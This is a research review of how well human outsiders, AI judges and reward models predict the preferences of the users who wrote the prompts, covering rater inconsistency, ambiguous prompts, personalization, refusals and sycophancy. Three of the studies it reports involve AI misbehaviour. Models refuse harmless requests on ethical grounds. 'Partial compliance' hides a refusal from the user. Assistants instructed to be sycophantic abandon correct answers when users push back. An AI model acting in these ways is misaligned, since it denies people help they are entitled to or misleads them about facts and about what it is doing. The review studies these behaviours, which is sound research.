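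The judges agreed with one another (alpha 0.78) much more closely than the participants did, but as the Emily example shows, they could all make the same mistake. Other cases had no correct answer. Three participants thought a draft message to a childcare service violated the children's privacy by including their names, while two thought it was fine. A single score can't match both groups, and the parent who sent the message might agree with either.

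### Developers choosing between two pieces of code

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 AI judges, including two reward models, could predict which answers developers chose for their own requests. They collected about 500 choices in each of three settings: accepting a suggested completion while writing code, asking a chatbot for code, and telling a model how to edit selected code. For completions, they kept only cases where the developer had picked the second suggestion, to exclude people who had accepted the first without comparing.

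The best judges matched the developer's choice on 68% of completions, 67% of chat answers and 56% of edits. Judges often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, and these figures exclude those cases. With them included, the best scores were 61%, 58% and 47%.

For code completions, the judges gave more weight than developers did to sound logic and less to clarity. In chats, they overvalued explanations and undervalued details specific to the developer's problem. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity can depend on a team's conventions, which the developer knows but the judge has no access to. A newer model would probably be less sensitive to the order of the responses, but it would still lack this information unless someone supplied it.

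In this study, unlike in the three large datasets, human outsiders also judged some of the same pairs. The majority's choice matched the developer's on 25 of 30 completions, 20 of 30 edits and 21 of 30 chat answers. People may therefore be better than AI judges at predicting what a developer will choose, especially for completions. But with only 30 examples per setting, each percentage could be off by 13 points or more, and the majority's 70% on chats is barely above the best AI judge's 67%. The majority also missed about a third of the developers' choices on edits and chats, so an AI judge that always chose what the majority chose would miss them too.

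## How much of the disagreement is inconsistency in the ratings themselves?

Users and outsiders will sometimes disagree even when they want the same thing, because people click carelessly, change their minds and choose almost at random between answers they find equally good. An outsider whose choices differ from a user's a third of the time may therefore have misunderstood the user less often than that.

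Inconsistency could explain most of the disagreement in some studies where users and experts agree on 70-odd percent of pairs. However, that conclusion relies on an estimate of users' consistency from only ten people. On SciArena, which has measured how often people agree with their own earlier ratings and with other people's, inconsistency seems to explain about a third of the disagreement. Users' ratings also contain biases that asking them to rate the same responses again would not reveal.

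### The highest agreement two inconsistent raters can reach

Suppose a user and an outsider share a preference for one of two responses, but each sometimes picks the other by mistake. If the user errs with probability e, they repeat their choice when they are right both times or wrong both times. Their repeat agreement, R, is therefore

R = (1 − e)² + e²

which rearranges to 2R − 1 = (1 − 2e)². The user and the outsider likewise agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their agreement, A, satisfies 2A − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Replacing the error rates with each side's repeat agreement gives

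2A − 1 = √((2R₁ − 1)(2R₂ − 1))

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured how often users repeat their own ratings. Participants compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history, though many probably no longer needed the answers. One answer came from a model that had notes about their life, and the other came from the same model without the notes. When ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer in 51, or 68%. The closest figure for experts is the 79.4% agreement between the two graduate students who checked Chatbot Arena's GPT-3.5 battles.

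For the users, 2R − 1 is 0.36 and its square root is 0.6, which means they err on 20% of pairs. For the experts, 2R − 1 is 0.588 and its square root is 0.767, an error rate of about 12%. The noise ceiling is then

A = (1 + 0.6 × 0.767) / 2 = 73%

Two such raters would disagree on 27% of pairs even if their underlying preferences were identical. The experts who checked VisionArena agreed with voters 72% of the time. That rate alone is not evidence that the two groups had different preferences.

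The correlation between two sets of scores also has a maximum, which is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.262 between a model's predictions and people's ratings of how safe images looked. Because the ratings were unreliable, the maximum was 0.737, so the correlation corrected for this limit is 0.262 / 0.737, or about 0.36.

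A similar correction greatly raises the correlation between users' ratings and those of the crowdworkers who reread emotional chatbot conversations for Svikhnushina and Pu. If the crowdworkers' alpha of 0.11 measures one person's reliability, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.27 and couldn't correlate above about 0.52 with even a perfectly consistent user. If their correlation of 0.32 is for that average, the corrected figure is about 0.6, close to GPT-4's 0.58.

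### Why 73% may be the wrong ceiling

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* points out that a ceiling applies only to the population that supplied the ratings, but the 73% combines two studies with different people, questions and models. Agreement between experts is also only a stand-in for how often one expert would give the same rating twice. Experts with different tastes will agree with each other less often than with themselves, which would make the ceiling too low.

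Other plausible inputs give quite different answers. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of outside annotators agreed on 72.1% of their picks. Researchers voting in SciArena made the same choice 94% of the time when they voted again on the same comparison.

| Users' repeat agreement | Figure used for experts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 68.0% (all 75 pairs) | 79.4% | 73% |
| 73.9% (answers first called "much better") | 79.4% | 77% |
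| 58.6% (answers first called "slightly better") | 79.4% | 66% |
| 68.0% | 72.1% | 70% |
| 68.0% | 94% | 78% |

Sampling error adds to this. With only 75 comparisons, the users' true figure could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, which would put the ceiling between 65% and 79%.

The 68% may also be too low to compare with arena checks that leave out ties. The participants had preferred one response in all 75 pairs the first time, and the study seems to count a second verdict of "about the same" as inconsistent. In the main data, participants called 18% of pairs about the same. If they did so on 18% of the repeats, they chose the same response as before in about 83% of the rest, and the ceiling would be 81%.

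The mix of easy and hard pairs also matters. In the memory study, an AI screener chose 15 of each participant's 100 candidate pairs, favoring those in which the notes had changed the answer most. People may find it harder to decide whether they want an assistant to bring up their personal life than whether GPT-4-Turbo beat GPT-3.5. In the GPT-3.5 battles, the two experts agreed with the voters 78% of the time on average, above the 73% ceiling. According to the formula, those voters would have repeated about 78% of their choices, not 68%.

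Raters may become less consistent as models improve and the differences between answers become harder to judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified evaluators were often inconsistent on complex, high-quality responses. But the study had one person judge each pair of responses in one order and a different person judge it in the other, so some of the inconsistency was disagreement between people.

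Even on a single set of pairs, raters can fall short of the ceiling without having conflicting preferences. Suppose raters compare pairs of landlord letters, half of which differ only in tone and half only in legal accuracy. Tenants are certain about tone and guess about legal accuracy, while housing lawyers do the reverse. Each group repeats 75% of its choices, so the formula gives a ceiling of 75%. But the two groups agree only 50% of the time, because one of them is guessing on every pair. If both were certain about the same half and preferred the same letters in it, they would agree 75% of the time.

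Shared biases, by contrast, increase agreement. If users and experts are both drawn to bold text, they will pick the same worse answer more often than if their errors were independent. Their agreement could then reach or exceed the ceiling set by inconsistency in their ratings, even while they disagree about the substance.

SciArena allows a better test because both figures come from the same site. If the specialists who rejudged its votes were as consistent as the voters, inconsistency alone would limit agreement to 94%. Actual agreement was 82%, so inconsistency would account for 6 of the 18 points of disagreement, and differences in preference, knowledge or purpose would account for the other 12. However, some voters may have remembered their first choice, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

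A model that predicts people's choices can also be right more often than people repeat those choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on clear preferences as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated them. But mistakes in either of a person's two judgments can lower repeat agreement, while a perfect predictor is compared with only one of those judgments. Depending on how evenly the difficulty is spread across pairs, a perfect predictor would match 74% to 85% of people's clear preferences, or 68% to 80% of their choices on all 75 pairs. This much inconsistency therefore wouldn't fully explain why predictions of HUMAINE votes stopped at 66%.

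### When there is no settled preference to repeat

Some ratings change because the person had no real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for cases where one participant had scored nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of 683 cases (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100.

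Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were identical. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the content, such as a greeting, gave no basis for a stable preference. Another 14 were "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. An outsider can fail to predict such a score without misunderstanding what the user wanted.

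PRISM probably makes people look less consistent than they would be in direct comparisons. The same greeting might have scored 10 next to friendlier answers and 100 next to worse ones. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that even in one sitting, people's scores and rankings agreed on the best of four models only 68.8% of the time.

Inconsistent raters may also lean in one direction, in which case averaging won't cancel their errors. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful other people's prompts are, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in scores could come from the scale, since someone who scores everything near 100 will look consistent.

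Outside raters can accept a response they just rejected as their own choice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained why. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed them the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. They failed to report the swap in 91% of those trials. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the swapped answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

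That 91% isn't the share of choices people made at random. Some participants may have noticed the swap but not wanted to object, and Wu didn't ask them to choose again. Participants were also reading answers to questions they hadn't asked. Someone who needed the answer would have more reason to notice the swap, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Ratings that follow the description of the model

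Asking people to repeat a rating reveals random errors, but not a bias that affects both ratings. Expectations can create such a bias. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. Participants first saw a web page that introduced the model by name and showed its supposed capabilities. A third read an accurate description, a third read about a better model than the one they would use, and a third about a worse one. All participants then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

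Before starting, people who expected the better model rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected the worse one rated it 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. GPT-5's scores for the quality of people's work depended on which model they had actually used, and how the model was described had no significant effect.

Morabito and colleagues also found that, on two questionnaires, changes in people's opinions of the model during the session were strongly related to whether it had met their expectations (standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50). The changes had no significant relation to the quality of the work (−0.01 and 0.11).

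They conclude that people "are still rating the pitch, not the product", which goes too far. Someone who read an accurate description of an excellent model and then did excellent work with it had no reason to change their opinion, so analyzing changes in opinion can't show that performance didn't matter to the opinion itself. GPT-5's scores were also noisy. They correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about as closely as the human raters' scores correlated with one another, and this noise weakens any measured relationship between the scores and people's opinions.

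Morabito and colleagues extend their concern to arena votes, but arenas hide the models' names until after the vote. Expectations are more likely to affect thumbs-up ratings inside a named product. If the user has heard that the assistant is the best available and the outsider hasn't, they may disagree about whether an answer deserves a thumbs up. The user might well give the same rating again next week, in which case a noise-ceiling calculation would count the disagreement as a real difference of preference. Expectations should have less effect on a choice between two answers from the same assistant, because they apply to both.

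### Standards that rise over time

People's standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyzes 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that stayed the same. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for a given pair. It rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

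A change in who was voting doesn't explain this. When the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.3 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote. The trend held after controls for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty. However, the data contain no prompt text, so people might have asked harder questions in ways those controls missed. Voters are also identified by network address, which several people can share.

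Choices between the two answers were much steadier. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months of the data, but there were few votes then.

A user and an outsider who rate the same answer a year apart could therefore disagree on whether it was acceptable, even if both would have preferred it to the alternative. This matters for studies that ask outsiders to rerate old conversations, especially those that measure agreement by exact matches.

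The researchers removed most of the drift. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly change from votes on pairs without that model, then subtracted it from the votes on pairs that included the model. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could do something similar by keeping a few old models in its tests. The drift is too slow to explain the disagreements in the memory retest, which took place after only three days.

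### Finding the careless voters

Either carelessness or close calls could explain those disagreements. In Cai and Li's formula, a user with attentiveness 0.6 repeats 68% of their choices if everyone agrees which answer is better. A fully attentive user also repeats 68% if people split 80 to 20 on each pair. People in the retest repeated "much better" ratings more often than "slightly better" ones, which suggests that close calls caused some of the disagreements, though with so few pairs the difference could be chance.

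Cai and Li try to separate careless users from attentive ones without asking anyone to repeat a choice:

1. The developer shows each user pairs of answers from two models, one known to be stronger.
2. Engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate μ, how often an attentive person prefers the stronger model.
3. The developer counts how often each user picks the stronger model. A user with attentiveness η should do so at a rate of 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).
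4. An algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users. It works out how attentive each user probably is, updates the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats until the numbers settle.
5. The developer keeps the choices of users who are probably attentive enough and discards the rest.

Suppose μ is 74%, and the algorithm estimates that 80% of users have an attentiveness of 0.98 and the rest 0.2. Attentive users will pick the stronger model about 74% of the time and careless ones about 55%. Someone who picks it 36 times out of 50 has a 99% chance of being attentive, while someone who picks it 27 times has a 5% chance. Shorter histories are much weaker evidence. A user who picks the stronger model only twice in five votes still has a 59% chance of being attentive.

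The method depends on a good estimate of μ. A fully attentive user with a μ of 60% picks the stronger model 60% of the time, but so does a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 and a μ of 100%. The method also fails when the two models are equally good, because attentive and careless users then split their votes the same way.

Cai and Li tested the filter on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. They trained one assistant on all the choices and another on only those of the most attentive 80% of users. Filtering raised the assistant's win rate against its untrained starting point by 1 to 6 percentage points in their main tests. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model, although filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

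All the simulated users got their preferences from the same reward model, so they differed in attentiveness but not in what they wanted. The simulation therefore couldn't show how many careful users with unusual needs the filter would discard. The experts who estimate μ are also outsiders, so whether the filter keeps a user depends partly on how often that user favors the model that outsiders consider stronger.

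## On which requests do outsiders miss what the user wanted?

Raters can be careless on any request, but not knowing the user's purpose should make outsiders misjudge responses only on some. An outsider can check a sum without knowing why the user needed it. Outsiders are more likely to make mistakes when a prompt has several reasonable readings, or when the best answer depends on who is asking. Refusals are also hard for outsiders to judge, because they have to guess what the user meant to do with the answer.

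Users and outsiders differ most clearly over refusals. Arena users voted against answers that refused a request on ethical grounds much more consistently than AI judges did when shown the same answers. AI judges also failed to predict which personalized suggestions would satisfy the researchers who had asked for them. Studies of ambiguous prompts have shown that outsiders disagree with one another, but haven't shown which of them understood what the user wanted.

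### Prompts with more than one reasonable reading

Suppose someone types "I have too much mint, what should I do?" One response gives recipes for mint tea and tabbouleh. The other explains how to dig up the runners and move the plant into a pot. The recipes are better if the mint is a large bunch on the kitchen counter, and the digging instructions are better if it is taking over a flower bed.

Suppose also that 70% of the people who type this mean the kitchen and 30% mean the garden. Outsiders who guess in those proportions will agree with each other, and with the author, in

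0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of cases. If they all assume the likelier reading, they will agree with each other every time but with the author only 70% of the time. A reward model trained on their labels would favor the recipes, and nothing in the data would show that some authors wanted the other answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at why outsiders disagree with each other. They used MultiPref, which has 10,000 preference pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000. Three to five people had rated each pair, and most of the prompts came from real users. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them felt strongly.

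Three of the researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Prompts with several valid readings contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2, or roughly 8% and 5% of all pairs. Differences over length were about twice as common. In one ambiguous case, the user told the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust server, while the other displayed a command line and waited for instructions.

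These percentages come from small samples. They also leave out every pair where the raters misread the prompt in the same way, so outsiders may misread prompts more often than they disagree about what they mean.

An assistant could avoid guessing by asking where the mint is. But Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave such questions an average of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for responses that covered several readings. They also examined the 50 prompts that seemed most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests. Six were ambiguous prompts that one model had answered with a question, and the question lost five times. The judge may be right for some users, who would rather skim both recipes and gardening advice than answer a question. But a judge that sees only the first reply can't give credit for the better answer that might follow.

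Outsiders agree with each other more when someone tells them what to assume. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, had GPT-4o classify 3,580 prompts from five collections used to test models. It labelled 76% as open-ended and 18% as missing essential information. The best answer to "Is coffee good for you?", for example, may depend on whether the person has high blood pressure. Malaviya and colleagues had language models invent such details for 1,881 prompts, then compared judgments made with and without those details.

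The details raised agreement by about 3 to 10 percentage points among AI judges and 3 to 5 points among people. Raters also cited style as a reason less often, and in some comparisons a different model won. The procedure may explain part of the increase among people, because those who saw the details had to check both responses against each detail before choosing.

The details were invented, so raters who all learn that the mint is in a flower bed will agree on the digging instructions even if the real user wanted recipes. The experiment therefore shows that missing information causes outsiders to disagree with one another, but not whether supplying it brings them closer to the user. The search study by Wakeling and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it does, since strangers often differed from the searcher even when they had the searcher's own description.

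### Answers that depend on who is asking

Even when a prompt is clear, an outsider may not know what response would suit the person who wrote it. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* examined this with MyScholarQA, a research assistant that infers a profile of the user from papers they choose, suggests ways to tailor a report to that profile, and then writes the report. In tests with made-up users and an AI judge, MyScholarQA compared well with other research tools.

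The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each. Participants brought five papers and three questions of their own, and thought aloud while they used the system. They were satisfied with 73% of the 1,044 items they judged. One of the researchers went through the rest and sorted the objections. The nine most common were:

| Part of the output | What the user objected to | Share of rejected items |
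|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that didn't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | A claim about all the user's work that was true of only some | 17.9% |
| Profile | A convention of the whole field, presented as the user's own habit | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" when the user is Y | 12.2% |
| Suggested step | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| Suggested step | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
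| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignored one of the requirements | 22.8% |

Some of these objections depend on things only the user knows. For instance, a suggested step may be too narrow for a user who wants to cover more of the topic. But a careful outsider could notice that a report had ignored a requirement, so not all nine errors are evidence that the user knew something outsiders couldn't.

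None of the nine had shown up in the earlier automatic tests, which measured other things, such as whether citations were accurate. The researchers therefore gave four AI judges a fairer test, in which they had to predict whether the user was satisfied. The judges received the same papers and other context as the user, a definition of each kind of error and six worked examples. For every rejected item, the test included two that the same user had liked, one of which closely resembled the rejected item in style. Always answering "satisfied" would have been right two-thirds of the time, and none of the judges did significantly better.

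A different prompt, or a judge trained on many more ratings, might have done better. No human outsider tried the task, and participants didn't rate anything twice, so it isn't clear how predictable their ratings were. Participants also rejected some suggestions mainly because they doubted that the system could carry them out.

Outsiders can also rate a response too highly because they know too little about the user. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer general questions about health and money. An AI judge that knew nothing about the user rated the advice about 5 out of 7, or "safe". The judge then rated how safe the same advice was for fictional users created by healthcare and finance professionals. For those with several serious problems, such as debt, illness and isolation, the rating fell to about 3, or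 "somewhat unsafe".

Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five personal facts to the prompts, but this didn't fully close the gap. The researchers didn't check the judge's scores against human experts. The people in the profiles were also imaginary, so nobody knows how real people in their situations would have rated the advice. Someone deep in debt might welcome a risky suggestion that a financial adviser would warn them against.

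### Refusals

Users strongly dislike refusals, especially ethical ones. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 single-prompt Chatbot Arena battles. A classifier that was 88% accurate in testing separated ethical refusals ("I can't help with that because it may be harmful") from technical ones ("I don't have access to live data"). Ethical refusals won 8% of their battles and technical refusals 16%, compared with 36% for ordinary answers. When an ethical refusal faced an ordinary answer, it won 4% of the time.

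In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same battles. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama did. Comparing these figures with the users' 8% exaggerates the gap, because users called many more ties than the AI judges did. The next table shows how often each kind of response won when ties are left out.

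| Response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

AI judges were more lenient than users only when a refusal gave an ethical reason. The two groups treated technical refusals much alike, so a general tolerance for unhelpful answers doesn't explain the difference. Pasch suspects that it comes from the judges' own safety training, but the votes can't show the cause, and newer judges may behave differently.

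The AI judges still chose the other response more often than the ethical refusal. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, when human raters disagreed about a pair in which one response complied and the other refused, an AI judge chose the response that complied in 68% of pairs and the refusal in 18%.

Pasch takes no position on whether the users or the AI judges were right. The users have a good case when the request was harmless. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that had led to an ethical refusal. The others included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. An outsider who approves of refusing those is probably undervaluing what the user needed.

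Users were somewhat more forgiving of refusals when the tool had flagged the prompt. Refusals lost about eight times as often as they won on unflagged prompts, and about four times as often on flagged ones. So even when there was a plausible reason to refuse, most users who picked a winner chose the other response. Some arena visitors may send a forbidden request just to see which model will answer it, and then vote for the one that does.

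Refusals also drive away some users outside arenas. A model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer a nearly identical one on another, because its choice of words is partly random. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched two large collections of chat logs for such cases and checked whether the user sent another message. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that gave precise estimates, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of those six, users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, apparently because persistent users were retrying the request, so continuing a conversation is not always a sign of satisfaction.

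### Which kind of refusal?

Some ways of refusing annoy people less, but reward models don't always score them highly. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate eight exchanges each. Every prompt came with a motive for the participant to imagine. When the prompt asked for classic jokes, the benign motive was to collect them for a coffee-table book, and the malicious one was to find jokes to use against particular groups.

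The assistant either answered in full or did one of four other things:

- It refused without giving a reason.
- It refused and explained why.
- It declined but offered something related.
- It gave general information while leaving out anything the user could act on, and never said that it was refusing. Zheng and colleagues call this partial compliance.

Participants liked full answers best, even when they imagined a malicious motive. Of the other four types of response, they liked partial compliance best. It lowered ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

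Five reward models and a GPT-4o judge scored the same kinds of response. They often gave partial compliance the lowest score of the four, and several gave a flat refusal the highest score of all when the motive was malicious. But Zheng and colleagues report that the models tended to favor full answers and partial compliance for harmless-looking prompts with benign motives. The models therefore disagreed with participants most clearly when the motive was malicious. Participants' ratings are the weakest guide to what an assistant should do in those cases, because someone pretending to want jokes that hurt people will naturally be happier to receive them.

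There may also be a good reason to score partial compliance low. Suppose the tenant has lost a key and asks how to open the front door without it. A flat refusal is irritating, but the tenant then knows to look elsewhere. After a few general remarks about locks, they might think the assistant knows nothing more. Zheng and colleagues present partial compliance as a way to keep users engaged, but it works partly by hiding the refusal.

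*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, a 2026 study, found that adding an honest explanation to occasional refusals raised average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. Participants were still more satisfied with answers the AI had made up than with refusals. A developer who relied on satisfaction alone would therefore choose made-up answers over honest refusals.

The lost key also shows that knowing what the user wanted can't settle every disagreement about refusals. In the mint example, the author's purpose decides which answer is better. But someone asking how to open a door might want to get into a former partner's flat, and that purpose is the reason to refuse. An outsider who approves of the refusal is considering the former partner, whom the user has ignored. Usually neither outsiders nor the assistant can tell whether the person has lost a key or wants to break in. Users' own ratings can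 show how much a refusal hurts the people who ask, but someone else has to estimate the harm it prevents.

### Which studies asked the person who wrote the prompt?

Only two of these comparisons include judgments from both an outsider and the person who wrote the prompt: Pasch's analysis of arena votes and the interviews about MyScholarQA. In both, the outsider was an AI model. Much of the evidence on code also relies on AI models as outsiders, though it includes a few humans. Kireyev observed how prompt writers behaved but had no outsiders' ratings for comparison.

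The rest is inference from studies that didn't compare real users with outsiders. Zhang and colleagues compared outsiders with other outsiders, and Malaviya and colleagues gave raters an invented user. Participants in the refusal experiment by Zheng and colleagues imagined a motive for someone else's prompt, and the "users" in the privacy study hadn't written their prompts either. It is reasonable to conclude that human outsiders sometimes misread an ambiguous prompt, but none of these studies measured how often.

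The closest direct evidence is Chouldechova and Mease's test with shortened search queries. A similar test for assistants would be fairly simple. After an arena visitor votes on an ambiguous prompt, the site could ask what they meant. Researchers could then show strangers the prompt and both answers, and ask them to guess the visitor's meaning and choose the better answer. If strangers who guessed correctly agreed with the visitor's vote much more often than those who guessed wrong, misreading would explain part of the gap between users' and outsiders' ratings.

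## Where do users approve of answers that experts mark down?

A user can know exactly what they wanted and still miss what is wrong with the answer. Suppose a tenant asks whether they were right to shout at their landlord, and the assistant says yes. The tenant may rate that answer highly because it takes their side, while an outsider might think it bad advice.

People give higher ratings to assistants that agree with them. When people talked to an AI about their own conflicts, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. There is less evidence that experts mark down the particular answers users like, and very little evidence about which side was right. In studies of mental health advice and medical consultations, experts mostly preferred the same answers as everyone else.

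### Talking through a real quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* in 2026 adds a third experiment with 801 more people.

In one of the original experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as leaving someone out, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers told the model to treat some participants' actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and others' as the opposite. In the other experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum where strangers decide who was in the wrong, then read one AI response. The table shows how much ratings changed when the AI took the person's side instead of opposing them.

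| What people rated | Own conflict | Imagined conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's responses | +0.46 | +0.64 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.43 | +0.47 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.45 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 | +2.07 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −1.34 |

The trust scale ran from 0 to 7, and all the other scales ran from 1 to 7. Repairing the relationship meant apologizing, doing something to make things better, or changing one's own behavior.

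The people with real conflicts rated their own conversations, so these are users' own ratings. The effect on quality ratings was modest. Its confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A randomly chosen person whose assistant had agreed with them would therefore give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 59% of the time, with ties split evenly. In HUMAINE's votes, which compared less extreme responses, the more sycophantic response won 53% to 57% of the time.

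Participants did not seem to notice that the assistant was taking their side regardless of what they had done. They used words such as "objective" and "fair" to describe the agreeing model about as often as other participants did for the disagreeing one. In the third experiment, people rated the same reply lower if they thought an AI had written it rather than a person, but it had much the same influence on their view of the conflict. Bad advice can therefore affect people even if they give it a low rating.

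It is harder to say whether people were wrong to approve. Reddit users had judged the person in each imagined conflict to be at fault after hearing only one side, but nobody outside the conversation judged the real conflicts. The researchers chose to ask about ambiguous situations, so some participants had probably behaved well, and the disagreeing model criticized them anyway. Someone who had done nothing wrong had good reason to give eight turns of criticism a low rating, and may have had no reason to apologize.

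The experiments had no neutral assistant for comparison. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. The results therefore show that an assistant's agreement makes people more certain of their position and more favorable to the assistant, but they don't show how many people it misled. The experiments also measured people's intentions, shortly after the chat. The closest evidence of actual behavior is the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read or heard disagreement, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the rest.

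### Four versions of one assistant

If people prefer agreement, they might also prefer an assistant that gives up correct answers when they object. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. Two hundred people discussed three policy questions (such as whether a four-day working week should become standard) with one version and rated it on five-point scales. Another 198 people wrote two complaint emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors, and revised them with the assistant's feedback.

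| Version | Instructions | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version | Improvement in emails (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Judge claims on their merits and disagree when appropriate | 81.9% | – | +0.34 |
| Baseline | None | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | Validate the user and disagree very gently | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | Agree even when the facts say otherwise | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.24 |

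The accuracy figures come from a separate test in which a simulated user repeatedly pushed the assistant toward a wrong answer. Without that pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54% on general-knowledge questions, so the instructions had changed how readily the assistant gave in rather than how much it knew.

People rated the objective version as the least respectful and least satisfying. They also trusted it less than the baseline. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline. Accuracy under pressure fell from 60% with the baseline to 9% with the most sycophantic version, while satisfaction hardly changed. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have missed this drop, but would also have had no reason to make the assistant more sycophantic.

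This suggests that people may penalize disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. Cheng and colleagues' experiments can't separate these two effects, because they compared an assistant that always agreed with one that always disagreed.

Naveed and Fain's title slightly overstates what their data can show. The people who rated the assistants were discussing questions of opinion, so no answer key could show which version was more accurate. Raters might have been more forgiving of an assistant that disagreed with them about a fact and turned out to be right. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the tone.

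The emails were a direct result of the conversations, and an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts across the versions. But people who used the objective version added more to each email, about 15 words compared with 7 to 9 for the others. Writing a complaint about headphones may be too easy a task for better feedback to matter.

People became less sure of their opinion in 13.9% of policy discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. Some of them may have been too confident to begin with, in which case the version they liked least helped them, but nobody measured that.

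An earlier study, *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4-Turbo to check about 5,200 pairs of answers that users had voted on in Chatbot Arena for errors and other features. Other things being equal, the answer with fewer severe errors had a 63% chance of winning the user's vote, and a 76% chance of winning when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. For moderate errors the figures were 52% and 58%, and minor errors made almost no difference to either. Users favored answers that supported opinions they had stated, and generally disliked answers that admitted the model's limits.

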